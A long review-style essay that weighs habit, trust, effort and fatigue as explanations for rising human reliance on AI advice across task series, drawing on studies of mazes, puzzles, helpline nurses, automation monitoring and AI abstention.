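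Møller and colleagues interpret this as a growing risk of overreliance. Use clearly grew, but the AI was reliable until the third round, and using it was a sensible way to save time. To find out whether overreliance grew, they would have needed wrong answers from the AI in every round. In the third round, participants who had the deceptive AI and hadn't watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time, but they might have done just as badly if the AI had deceived them from the start. The researchers note that their result reflects the trust people had built up in the earlier rounds.

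The deceptive AI saved participants less time than the helpful one, and none with short videos. The researchers suspect that some participants became suspicious and spent time checking, and the records of what people did support this. With short videos, participants asked the AI and then watched the relevant part on 7.9% of questions when the AI was helpful and on 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. So some people noticed that something was wrong even after two rounds of good answers, though most did not check.

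### Habit as a third explanation

The participants who kept asking the AI may have decided each time that it was the best way to answer. Or they may have repeated what they did on earlier tasks without weighing up the effort of checking or how reliable the AI is. We can call this second possibility the habit explanation.

The third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It randomly assigned 592 US adults to do two small tasks with an AI chatbot, do two small tasks alone or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. The paper's easy tasks are very simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming one Olympic medalist.

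Participants who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone used it about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so working alone hadn't discouraged them, and the difference came from the first group's earlier use of the AI. The difference appeared on both later tasks and didn't depend on whether the first two had been easy or difficult.

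In this experiment, Yu and colleagues varied people's earlier experience at random, so they could show that it affected later choices. A long series of tasks with advice has no such comparison group, because everyone who reaches the 30th task has already done 29 with the AI. Fatigue also can't explain the effect, because two small tasks are too few to wear anyone out.

Habit may explain this, and the researchers mention inertia as a possible cause. But those who had started with the chatbot also agreed less that doing the tasks alone was faster, although participants who chose the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer on average. The researchers asked about this belief only after the last task, so people may have used the chatbot because they thought it was fast, or come to think it was fast because they had used it. Having used the chat window once may also have made it easier to use again,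 or participants may have taken the instruction to use it as a sign of what the researchers wanted.

One result from the alien puzzles conflicts with a simple version of the habit explanation. Among people without timers, those who got concurrent advice on only about a third of the puzzles overrelied on it more than those who got it on every puzzle. With timers, the difference disappeared. If accepting advice were a habit that strengthens with repetition, the group that got advice on every puzzle should have overrelied more. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the difference to scarcity, meaning people rely more on advice they get less often. However, opening a chat window and accepting an answer on the screen are different actions, and one may become a habit more easily than the other.

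It would be hard to tell habit from trust by comparing long and short sessions, as Zhang and colleagues did, because both could last through a break. Researchers could instead change the screen halfway through a series so that accepting the AI's answer requires a different action. This would disrupt a habit without making the AI less reliable or its advice harder to check. If overreliance dropped after the change and then gradually rose again, habit would be the likely cause.

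### What the studies with a rise have in common

The table adds Zhang and colleagues' experiment for comparison, along with *More Isn't Always Better*, which has a long series of tasks but gives its main results as averages.

| Study | People and tasks | Type of advice | AI accuracy | Change over the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 people, 50 biographies | Concurrent | 80% | Overreliance rose in three groups and fell in one |
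| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 316 people, mostly 15 to 30 puzzles | Concurrent, sequential or mixed | 70% | Mostly the same overreliers in both halves; no averages by half |
| Kornowicz and Thommes | 216 people, 40 predictions | Sequential, only after disagreement | 60% and 65% | No trend in switching |
| Møller and colleagues | 917 people, 9 questions | On request | High, but mostly wrong in round 3 for one group | More people asked the AI without watching |
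| Yu and colleagues, third study | 592 people, up to 4 small tasks | On request | Not reported | Earlier AI use led to more AI use |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | 348 people, 50 predictions | Sequential | 70% | Main results averaged over the series |

Reliance was not more likely to rise in the longer experiments, as it should have been if the effort explanation were right. AI use rose within nine questions in one study and after two tasks in another, while switching to the AI's answer stayed level over 40 predictions. These measures aren't directly comparable, because choosing to ask an AI is different from deferring to it. But the results suggest that people can come to use an AI more without a long series, and that a long series isn't enough to make them defer to it.

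The type of advice explains the differences between these results better. Only one sequential study, in which people answered before seeing the advice, measured whether reliance changed over time, and it found no trend. Reliance or use rose where people could skip finding their own answer because the advice was already there or they could ask for it. This fits the effort explanation, since deferring saves little effort once people have found their own answer.

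Differences in the AI's accuracy could explain these results just as well as whether its advice was sequential. The AI in the study without a trend was right on less than two thirds of the tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' AI was right on 80% and the helpful video assistant was more reliable still. People may come to rely more on an accurate AI, consistent with the trust explanation. The less accurate AI gave sequential advice and the more accurate ones didn't, so so few studies can't show which of the two matters.

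Existing data from the alien experiment could help test whether the type of advice matters. The experiment randomly assigned people to concurrent or sequential advice on the same kind of puzzle, from an equally accurate AI. If the type of advice matters, overreliance should rise more from puzzle to puzzle in the concurrent groups. Each group had only about 46 people, and those without timers saw about six imperfect recommendations each, so the comparison would detect only a large difference. A new experiment could give people 40 tasks with an AI that is right on either 65% or 90% of them, and show the advice either with the task or after a first answer.

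### Trends that researchers don't report

*More Isn't Always Better* would be well suited to testing whether reliance changes over a series of tasks. Participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, which took an estimated 50 minutes without a break, and the AIs were all exactly 70% accurate. But the researchers wanted to know how many AI advisers a person should have, and their main analyses average each participant's reliance over all 50 tasks. The 84 people with a single AI adviser made 4,200 decisions, enough to plot reliance over the series.

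This is understandable, since most researchers who use a long series do so to get more data from each participant, not to study the order. If they do look at the order, a clear rise is worth a paragraph or a paper, but they may report a flat result in one sentence, as Kornowicz and Thommes did, or leave it out. Drift can therefore look more common and stronger in published work than it is, even if nobody means to hide anything.

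Seeing only statistically significant results can make drift look much stronger than it is. Suppose that overreliance really rises by 4 percentage points over a series, and that a typical experiment measures the rise with a standard error of 4 points. About one experiment in six will then find a significant rise. The average rise in those experiments will be 10 points, because only estimates of about 8 points or more are significant. A reader who sees only those experiments will think that drift is two and a half times as strong as it is. These numbers are made up, but this kind of exaggeration happens in small experiments like Zhang and colleagues'.

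Another common practice, excluding participants who seem not to be trying, has the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who answered at least three puzzles in under three seconds each, and *More Isn't Always Better* dropped people who kept choosing the same option. Such rules remove careless participants, but also people who started out carefully and gave up halfway, whose effort declined most. A study of drift should report its results with and without the excluded participants.

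Reanalyzing old data would avoid the first problem, as long as the original researchers didn't decide whether to share their data based on the trend they found. Kornowicz and Thommes, Møller and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues have all made theirs available. Someone could collect such datasets from many experiments with a random task order and fit the same model to each, with separate trends for correct and wrong advice. Experiments in which reliance held steady would then count as much as those in which it rose.

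## Long sessions without AI advice and with older automation

People in several of these experiments answered faster as the series went on, but this may not show declining effort, because people also speed up on tasks where no AI gives them advice. In Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, 1,854 US adults each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. They took 31.7 seconds on average for the first pair, 21.1 for the second and 13.2 for the last.

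Davidson attributes the decline to learning, which is very plausible for the first few pairs. More than half of the drop came between the first pair and the second, and hardly anyone would be tired after judging one pair of posts. The policy is 77 words long, which takes about 19 seconds to read at four words a second, and anyone who had read it once could skip it after that. Even at the end, 13 seconds was long enough to read two posts of about 15 words each.

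The curve also flattens, as practice curves usually do. In Davidson's statistical model, response time is proportional to the task position raised to the power −0.273, so it falls by 17% each time the position doubles. If the curve continued to a 50th task, people would take about 66% less time on it than on the first. Zhang and colleagues' participants sped up by slightly less than that in the single session without explanations. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but ordinary practice could account for the whole speed-up in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

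Davidson's task has no correct answers, so accuracy can't show whether people also became less careful, but the data could still provide some clues. People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because they had to look at other things to tell the posts apart. If they stopped doing this, the gap would shrink towards the end of the series. In easy pairs, such as a racist post next to a harmless one, the vast majority of people chose the racist post. If more people chose the harmless post in later pairs, carelessness would be the likely reason.

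### Practice, fatigue and settling for less

If people answer faster because of practice, their accuracy should stay the same or rise. They may also answer faster because they settle for answers that seem good enough, which researchers call satisficing. Their accuracy should then fall, unless the extra care they took earlier wasn't improving it.

Fatigue doesn't make people think faster. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, people who had gone without sleep responded at more variable speeds and more often failed to respond. On one type of trial, they made about twice as many errors as when rested. Tired people answer faster only if they also decide that more thought isn't worth it. Rested but bored people may decide the same, while tired people may make an extra effort.

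Psychologists use models of evidence accumulation to separate these causes. In the simplest version, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running tally. Each piece of evidence moves the tally towards one of the answers, with some random noise, and the person responds when the tally reaches a threshold on either side. When evidence builds up faster, answers become quicker and more accurate. A lower threshold also makes answers quicker, but it makes them less accurate because noise more often carries the tally to the wrong side.

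Suppose someone spends 30 seconds on each task, 10 reading instructions and using the screen and 20 weighing the evidence, and is right 80% of the time. The standard formulas for this model then give these results.

| What changes | Time per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 s | 80% |
| No more time needed for instructions and screen | 20 s | 80% |
| Evidence builds up 3.3 times as fast | 20 s | 99% |
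| Threshold 32% lower | 20 s | 72% |
| Evidence builds up half as fast | 32 s | 67% |

Three of these changes shorten response time by exactly ten seconds, so researchers also need to compare accuracy to tell them apart. Settling for less may lower accuracy so little that a small study would miss the drop. In this example, halving the time spent weighing the evidence lowers accuracy by only 8 percentage points. The last row shows that fatigue by itself might make people less accurate and slightly slower.

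Practice can keep accuracy steady even as people become less careful. For example, if evidence builds up 40% faster and the person lowers the threshold by 30%, they spend half as long weighing the evidence and are still right 80% of the time. Researchers can detect the lower threshold by fitting the model to accuracy and to both the average and the spread of response times. But the model was developed for simple choices that take a second or two, so its estimates are less reliable when people read a text and think about it in several steps.

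### Long surveys and repeated choices

Survey researchers have long worried that people stop trying partway through a questionnaire. They look for "speeding" (answering too fast to have read the question) and "straightlining" (giving the same answer to a whole block of questions). As Davidson notes, some people speed through online surveys while others think carefully, so an average can hide very different behavior.

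Davidson's experiment is a type of survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature influences choices early and late in the series. In the moderation task, for example, people could have started by considering the slur, the topic, the replies and the number of likes, and ended by looking only for the worse slur. They would have become much faster, but their answers would hardly have changed for pairs in which one slur was clearly worse. Researchers could detect that people were ignoring the other features only from pairs with similar slurs.

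Very fast answers explain little of the decline in this experiment. Davidson excluded answers that took at most one second or more than two minutes, under 3% of the total, and the decline was about as steep with them included. But the participants had little time to get tired, since 15 pairs took under four minutes on average. They had also completed at least 50 earlier studies on the recruitment platform with a 99% approval rate, so they were probably more conscientious than most people who fill in surveys.

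### Decision fatigue and its critics

If people become careless within minutes in experiments, they should become even more careless over a full day of difficult decisions at work. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to put less effort into decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones adds up.

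The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a study of judges making parole decisions. They were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. The researchers argued that the order of cases was more or less random and that tired judges fell back on the easier and safer decision of keeping the prisoner in prison. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the debate that followed. Critics mainly argued that the effect was overestimated, and an unpublished study with a similar design found a weaker one. Later studies of judges have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue.

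A common problem in this research is that someone usually schedules the cases, so their order may not be random. If the hearings with the worst prospects tend to come just before a break, approvals will tend to fall before breaks even if the judges never get tired. Researchers also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a sign of fatigue. Andersson and colleagues point out that the predicted direction of the effect is rarely obvious beforehand but easy to justify afterwards. For example, either a shorter or a longer consultation could be read as a sign of fatigue, because a tired doctor might ask fewer questions or need more time for each.

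Telephone helplines avoid some of these problems because calls go to whoever is free. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) used about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at a Scottish helpline. It tested whether nurses more often referred callers to another health professional the same day, the safest but most conservative decision, the longer they had gone without a break. Andersson and colleagues mention earlier research in which urgency ratings rose with the time or workload since a break.

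They then ran a stricter test with data from a Swedish helpline, where nurses rate on a five-point scale how urgently a caller needs to see someone in person. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before getting access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent and more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

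Most of the calls weren't suitable for a fair comparison, so the two main tests used a few thousand each. One compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift, during the hours when both were taking calls. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the afternoon nurses. The other test compared calls just before a break with calls just after it.

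The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher, equivalent to rating one call in 14 a level higher. Ratings were slightly lower before breaks than after them. Nurses at the end of a shift chose their usual rating slightly more often, and those about to take a break did so slightly less often. In all four tests, Andersson and colleagues calculated that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

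That figure probably overstates the evidence, because it depends on how large an effect the researchers expected fatigue to have. According to their methods section, they allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. A small rise therefore fits "no effect" much better than the huge effects they allowed for. If we instead assume effects of about the size the study was designed to detect, the data on urgency at the end of a shift are about 1.4 times more likely if fatigue has an effect than if it has none, which is hardly evidence either way. The estimates are more convincing, because all four 95% intervals exclude an effect as large as the one the researchers were looking for. A large effect of fatigue is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is possible.

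In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Different people call at midnight, when other clinics are closed, which could explain a rise that someone might easily have reported as decision fatigue.

The nurses' calls lasted more than seven minutes on average, and those at the end of a morning shift were only about 17 seconds shorter than those at the start of an afternoon shift. These nurses already knew their job, so they had little left to learn during a shift. The large speed-ups in experiments may therefore come mostly from practice, though a nurse talking to a worried caller also can't hurry as easily as someone clicking through biographies.

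The nurses had software that guided them through a caller's symptoms, but Andersson and colleagues lacked the data most relevant to AI advice, which is how the nurses used that software. Tired nurses might have followed it more closely without this showing in the average urgency of their ratings.

### Watching automation for failures

Research on automation began with a different kind of task, in which a machine runs by itself and a person has to notice when it fails. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the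 share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. Both groups had been working equally long, so fatigue alone can't explain the difference. People who see the same level of performance for 20 minutes may decide they know what to expect and look at the display less often. This resembles the trust explanation, except that people may have learned that the system was predictable, not necessarily that it was good.

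Workload also affected how well participants monitored the automated system. When watching it was their only task, they noticed its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So complacency, meaning checking a system less than its error rate warrants, appeared only when checking took attention away from steering and managing fuel. This is what one would expect if people weigh the benefits of checking against the attention it takes from other tasks.

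People can also miss failures because of the vigilance decrement, a decline over time in how well they detect rare events. Researchers have found it in people who watch for cyberattacks, operate partly automated trains and supervise industrial processes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a paper about operators who search recordings of the seabed for threats, notes that fatigue and lack of sleep can make it harder to stay vigilant in a long search. Vigilance also declines on monotonous tasks without automation, so it can decline without any change in trust. In the simulator, people performed well when they had only the automation to watch, which suggests that 30 minutes of monotony wasn't the main problem there.

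### Checking everything and missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used a task closer to AI advice in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, most of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid, which they could check by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. A control group had to find the faults without the aid. The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block, when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

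Participants with the aid checked fewer readings over time, mainly dropping those that were useful but not necessary. They still opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The decline was mostly due to practice, since they had learned which checks they could skip without missing a mistake.

Even so, 18 of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, although 93% of the control group identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Participants who noticed the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent as little time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some people kept checking but no longer took in what they saw. A second experiment, with 88 students, supported this as one reason people followed wrong advice. People also skipped checks, or noticed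 a contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

Recording clicks, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing for an AI's sources, would have made these 11 people look like careful users. The time people spent looking at each reading distinguished those who missed the aid's mistake from the others better than the number of readings they opened, but only when the aid was wrong. While the aid was right, both groups spent the same amount of time per reading.

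### Tired operators who checked more

Another experiment with the same simulated system tested whether tired people rely more on an automated aid. Thirty-two engineering students each worked two long sessions a week apart, one during the day and one in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the daytime session for half of the students and the early-morning session for the other half.

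The students reported being much sleepier at night, but they checked the aid more carefully. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day, and took about 23 seconds to verify a diagnosis instead of 20. Seven of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone would produce one this large only about 4% of the time.

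The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and made an extra effort, perhaps also to stay awake. The students rated the work as more demanding and were slower at a secondary task, apparently because of this effort. A night without sleep also differs from an hour of classifying biographies, because people who have been up all night know they are tired and may worry about mistakes, whereas bored people may just want to finish.

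The daytime sessions also show that an average can hide a decline in some people's checking. Across all students, checking didn't change significantly from block to block. But the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had been checking less and less, and by the time it appeared they opened only 62% of the necessary readings. The nine who caught the mistake opened all of them.

### From watching displays to judging cases

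Someone watching a display for failures can miss one by looking away at the wrong moment, whereas someone judging biographies with an AI's advice has to answer every time, with the text and the advice on the same screen. They can still ignore the text, but they get another chance to pay attention with each new case. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one suggestion in five was also wrong, so mistakes weren't so rare that people might have stopped expecting them.

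In the flight simulator, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks. The participants with biographies had only one task and spent about 15 minutes on it in the single session. If overreliance really rose in that time, the older research on complacency doesn't readily explain why. That research applies better to offices, where people review an AI's work while answering messages and doing other tasks.

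The evidence accumulation model is easier to apply to AI advice than the research on watching displays because the model describes separate decisions. Concurrent advice can be treated as a head start for the AI's answer, with the tally starting partway to the threshold for that answer. Less effort should lower the threshold, and more trust in the AI should increase the head start. The table continues the earlier example with an AI that is right 80% of the time and a head start that initially covers 30% of the distance to the threshold.

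| What changes | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Average time weighing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 34% | 17 s |
| Less effort: threshold 32% lower | 88% | 52% | 7 s |
| More trust: head start covers 50% of the distance | 93% | 47% | 14 s |

Lower effort and higher trust both make people follow wrong advice more often. In this example, lower effort cuts the time spent weighing the evidence by more than half and barely changes how often people agree with correct advice. Higher trust saves less time and makes people agree with correct advice more often. This difference disappears if the threshold falls so low that the head start nearly reaches it, because people then accept almost any advice. The numbers also depend on the made-up starting values.

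In Zhang and colleagues' single session, agreement with correct advice rose, and response times fell by more than half. A moderately lower threshold alone doesn't produce both changes in this example, but a lower threshold combined with practice or growing trust could. Including some tasks without advice would let researchers separate the effect of practice from changes in the threshold and the head start.

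## Experiments that change the effort of checking advice

Researchers can make an AI's advice easier to check or increase the penalty for mistakes. If people then follow wrong advice less often, effort affects reliance, as the effort explanation assumes. That alone doesn't explain a rise in reliance over a series of tasks, because checking would also have to become less worthwhile as people go on.

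### When checking is worth it

We can write the effort explanation as a rule. A person checks the advice when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the believed chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking catches the error, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer and *c* is the effort of checking. The formula is only an illustration, and people don't calculate it before deciding. It assumes that people who don't check accept the AI's answer, and it ignores that people who check sometimes reject good advice.

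Suppose a wrong answer costs a participant 20 cents. She thinks the AI is wrong on one task in five and that she would catch half of its errors by checking, so she expects checking to save her 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 cents per task. At first, the effort of checking bothers her as much as losing 1.5 cents would, so she checks. By the 40th task she is bored and the effort bothers her as much as losing 2.5 cents would, so she stops.

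A second participant starts out the same and never gets bored. But after seeing many suggestions that looked right, he now thinks the AI is wrong only 12% of the time. Checking is worth 1.2 cents to him, less than the 1.5 cents it costs, so he stops too.

Both participants now answer faster and agree with the AI more, so boredom and trust produce the same trend. Raising the money at stake doesn't separate the two explanations either. If a wrong answer cost 30 cents, checking would be worth 3 cents to the bored participant and 1.8 cents to the trusting one, and both would start checking again. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people how often they think the AI is wrong, or change the effort of checking without changing that belief.

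Checking can also take less effort as a series goes on, because practice makes people quicker at it. The effort explanation therefore predicts drift only if the effect of boredom outweighs that of practice.

### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe a similar trade-off in words and test it in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a simulated AI's suggestion already on the screen. The suggestion was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

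Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's supposed path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Participants got feedback during practice but not in the main series. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was, to keep differences in trust out of the results.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
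|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; path drawn or no explanation | More overreliance on medium mazes than on easy ones; the drawn path reduced it only on hard mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Path drawn on the maze or written out in words | Less overreliance with the drawn path |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | No overreliance when the path turned blue at the wall |
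| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up to see the path | They gave up more for a path that saved more work |

The first study shows why explanations often fail to help. People can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so an explanation that draws the path saves them no effort. In a 50 × 50 maze, tracing the path takes far less work than finding the way out, and people who were shown the path followed fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right...") were so tedious to trace that they didn't help.

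The paper's estimates are probably in log-odds. If so, someone who follows half of the wrong suggestions on hard mazes that pay 1 cent each would follow about 28% of them if the mazes paid 50 cents. In the same study, drawing the path would lower that person's rate from 50% to about 8%. Making the AI's mistakes easy to see reduced deference to wrong suggestions more than raising the pay fiftyfold did. The drawn path may have worked so well because it both lowers *c* and raises *q*.

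The blue path is an extreme case, since it makes checking almost effortless and nearly certain to succeed. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, and the studies support this conclusion.

Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up to reduce the effort of checking. Participants chose between doing a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, and a computer adjusted the lower offer after each choice. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for a written one, or roughly 2 cents per maze. The real difference may be larger, because the formula printed in the paper keeps the lower offer from settling much below 33 credits. The amounts are still small enough that a slight increase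 in boredom could plausibly determine whether people who earn a few cents per answer check the advice.

None of the five studies shows whether that happens, because Vasconcelos and colleagues report only averages over the session. They limited the number of mazes to avoid fatigue and left change over time to future research. In their pay study, each participant earned 1 cent per maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Researchers could still use that study to test for change by comparing overreliance at the same pay rate between participants who received that rate in the first half and those who received it in the second.

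### Making people wait or answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think about the advice without making it easier to check. They showed 199 participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

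In the two ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The other three used what the researchers call cognitive forcing, which made participants click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

A required wait indirectly reduces the extra time that checking takes, because a participant who has to spend 30 seconds on a meal anyway can use that time to study the photo. A participant who has to answer before seeing the advice has already done much of the checking by the time it appears.

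When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants picked it too 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases in the ordinary designs and 27% in the forcing designs. Participants without any AI got the same meals right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance was 30% in the ordinary designs and 26% in the forcing designs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

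Forcing reduced overreliance on the main ingredient without clearly reducing reported trust. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.9 out of 5 in the ordinary designs and 3.7 in the forcing designs, which is not a significant difference. This is better evidence for the effort explanation than the effect of a pay rise would be, because the study also measured belief, though a single question about trust measures *p* only roughly.

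Buçinca and colleagues report an average for each type of design, but not how results changed over the course of the experiment. Each participant did two blocks of 13 meals, normally with a different design in each, and the order was random. Their data could therefore show whether the same design worked less well in the second block, after participants had already done 13 meals.

### Pay and feedback

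Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the three experiments in which they tested it. In the first, people tried to solve seven logic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Some worked alone, and others could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give correct answers on some puzzles and wrong ones on others.

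Participants opened the chat on more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot's advice was wrong, they followed the advice about 80% of the time. Accuracy was about 46% for people working alone, and for those with chatbot access it was 71% when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half.

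It isn't clear how much of this increase came from the money. The bonus raises *L*, but the immediate feedback should also raise *p*, because someone who loses 20 cents by copying a wrong answer learns that the chatbot made a mistake. A third group with the bonus but no feedback would have separated the two effects.

Comparing earlier puzzles with later ones would also help separate the effect of the bonus from that of feedback. A bonus should make people more careful from the first puzzle, whereas feedback can't have an effect until they have answered one. If the two groups were equally careful at first and differed later, feedback was probably responsible. Dolan reports only averages for the whole experiment, so the doubling doesn't show whether people grew more or less careful as it went on.

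Paying for accuracy doesn't always help. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice, which was wrong for half of the reviews. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer. On a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, so a mistake cost them $1.30 instead of 50 cents.

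The larger loss didn't make participants better at resisting wrong advice. The share of cases in which they rightly kept their own answer fell by 6 percentage points among those who saw no explanation and by 8 points among those who read an explanation written by ChatGPT, though these declines may be due to chance.

This fits the rule if *q* is close to zero. People can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones. On their own they get about 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing. No amount of money makes checking worthwhile for someone who can't find the errors. Participants in the maze study could see a path crossing a wall, so a higher bonus could make checking worthwhile for them. Haduong and Smith also report averages for each type of pay. They gave participants the pay conditions in random order, which keeps practice and boredom from distorting the comparison, but the averages can't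 show a trend over the series of tasks.

Time limits, as in some of Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, also discourage checking, because they make every second spent on it more costly.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Only one experiment in this group compared earlier and later tasks, and some of its participants followed the AI less as they went on. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as where to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each problem had four or five options, and the researchers considered two of them equally good and the rest clearly worse.

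Participants chose an option and rated their confidence. An explanation of about 150 to 250 words then appeared on screen, as if an AI were typing it, and ended with a recommendation. Participants then saw the problem again with their first choice already selected, and could confirm or change it. Nobody learned which answers were right. The experiment took about 15 minutes.

One group got advice on every task. The researchers told the other group that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, and these participants read "No advice available" on two of tasks 3 to 6. The researchers had actually picked those two tasks at random. In both groups, any advice the AI gave was to choose one of the two good options.

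On the last two tasks, everyone got a recommendation that differed from their first answer. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommendation, with a separate count for the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The paper calls this group "experts" as shorthand, though many of them probably weren't experts.

| Switched to the AI's answer on tasks 7 and 8 | Advice on every task | Sometimes no advice |
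|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Leaving out some advice thus made the self-rated experts more willing to take the rest. For everyone else, the effect was in the opposite direction but small, and possibly zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (*p* = 0.016) and matches the preregistered hypothesis.

Self-rated financial experts improved less than other people because they turned down so much good advice. Among people who always got advice, 65% of the experts' first answers on these two tasks were right, compared with 61% for everyone else. After the advice, 78% of the experts' answers were right, compared with 90% for everyone else.

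### How firm the decline is

To see when the difference arose, Wolczynski and colleagues compared the experts' behavior early and late in the series. They used only tasks on which an expert's first answer was wrong, because the AI mostly agreed with good answers in the early tasks. They divided each person's series at the first task on which the two groups were treated differently. This was the first time the AI gave no advice to one group, and the first time the researchers had set it to recommend an alternative to the other group even when the person's answer was already good.

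| Self-rated experts with a wrong first answer | Switched before | Switched after |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on every task | 57% (17 of 30) | 41% (24 of 58) |
| Sometimes no advice | 61% (20 of 33) | 67% (41 of 61) |

The counts follow from the percentages and the total of 182 answers in the paper. There is so little data that if five of the 30 early answers in the first row had gone the other way, there would have been no decline. The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.082 for the decline, above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the gap of 26 percentage points between the two groups afterwards, which has a *p*-value of 0.013.

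The problems also got harder. The last two came from a separate set, and people got 62% of them right at first, compared with about 75% of the first two. Both groups faced the same change, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but it could have affected the decline in the group that always got advice.

The paper also gives averages for three stages of the series. The share of wrong first answers that people corrected is roughly

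(final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

if nobody changed a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows this estimate with the other averages for people who always got advice. Confidence runs from 0 to 100.

| | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–6 | Tasks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | | | |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 42% | 42% | 37% |
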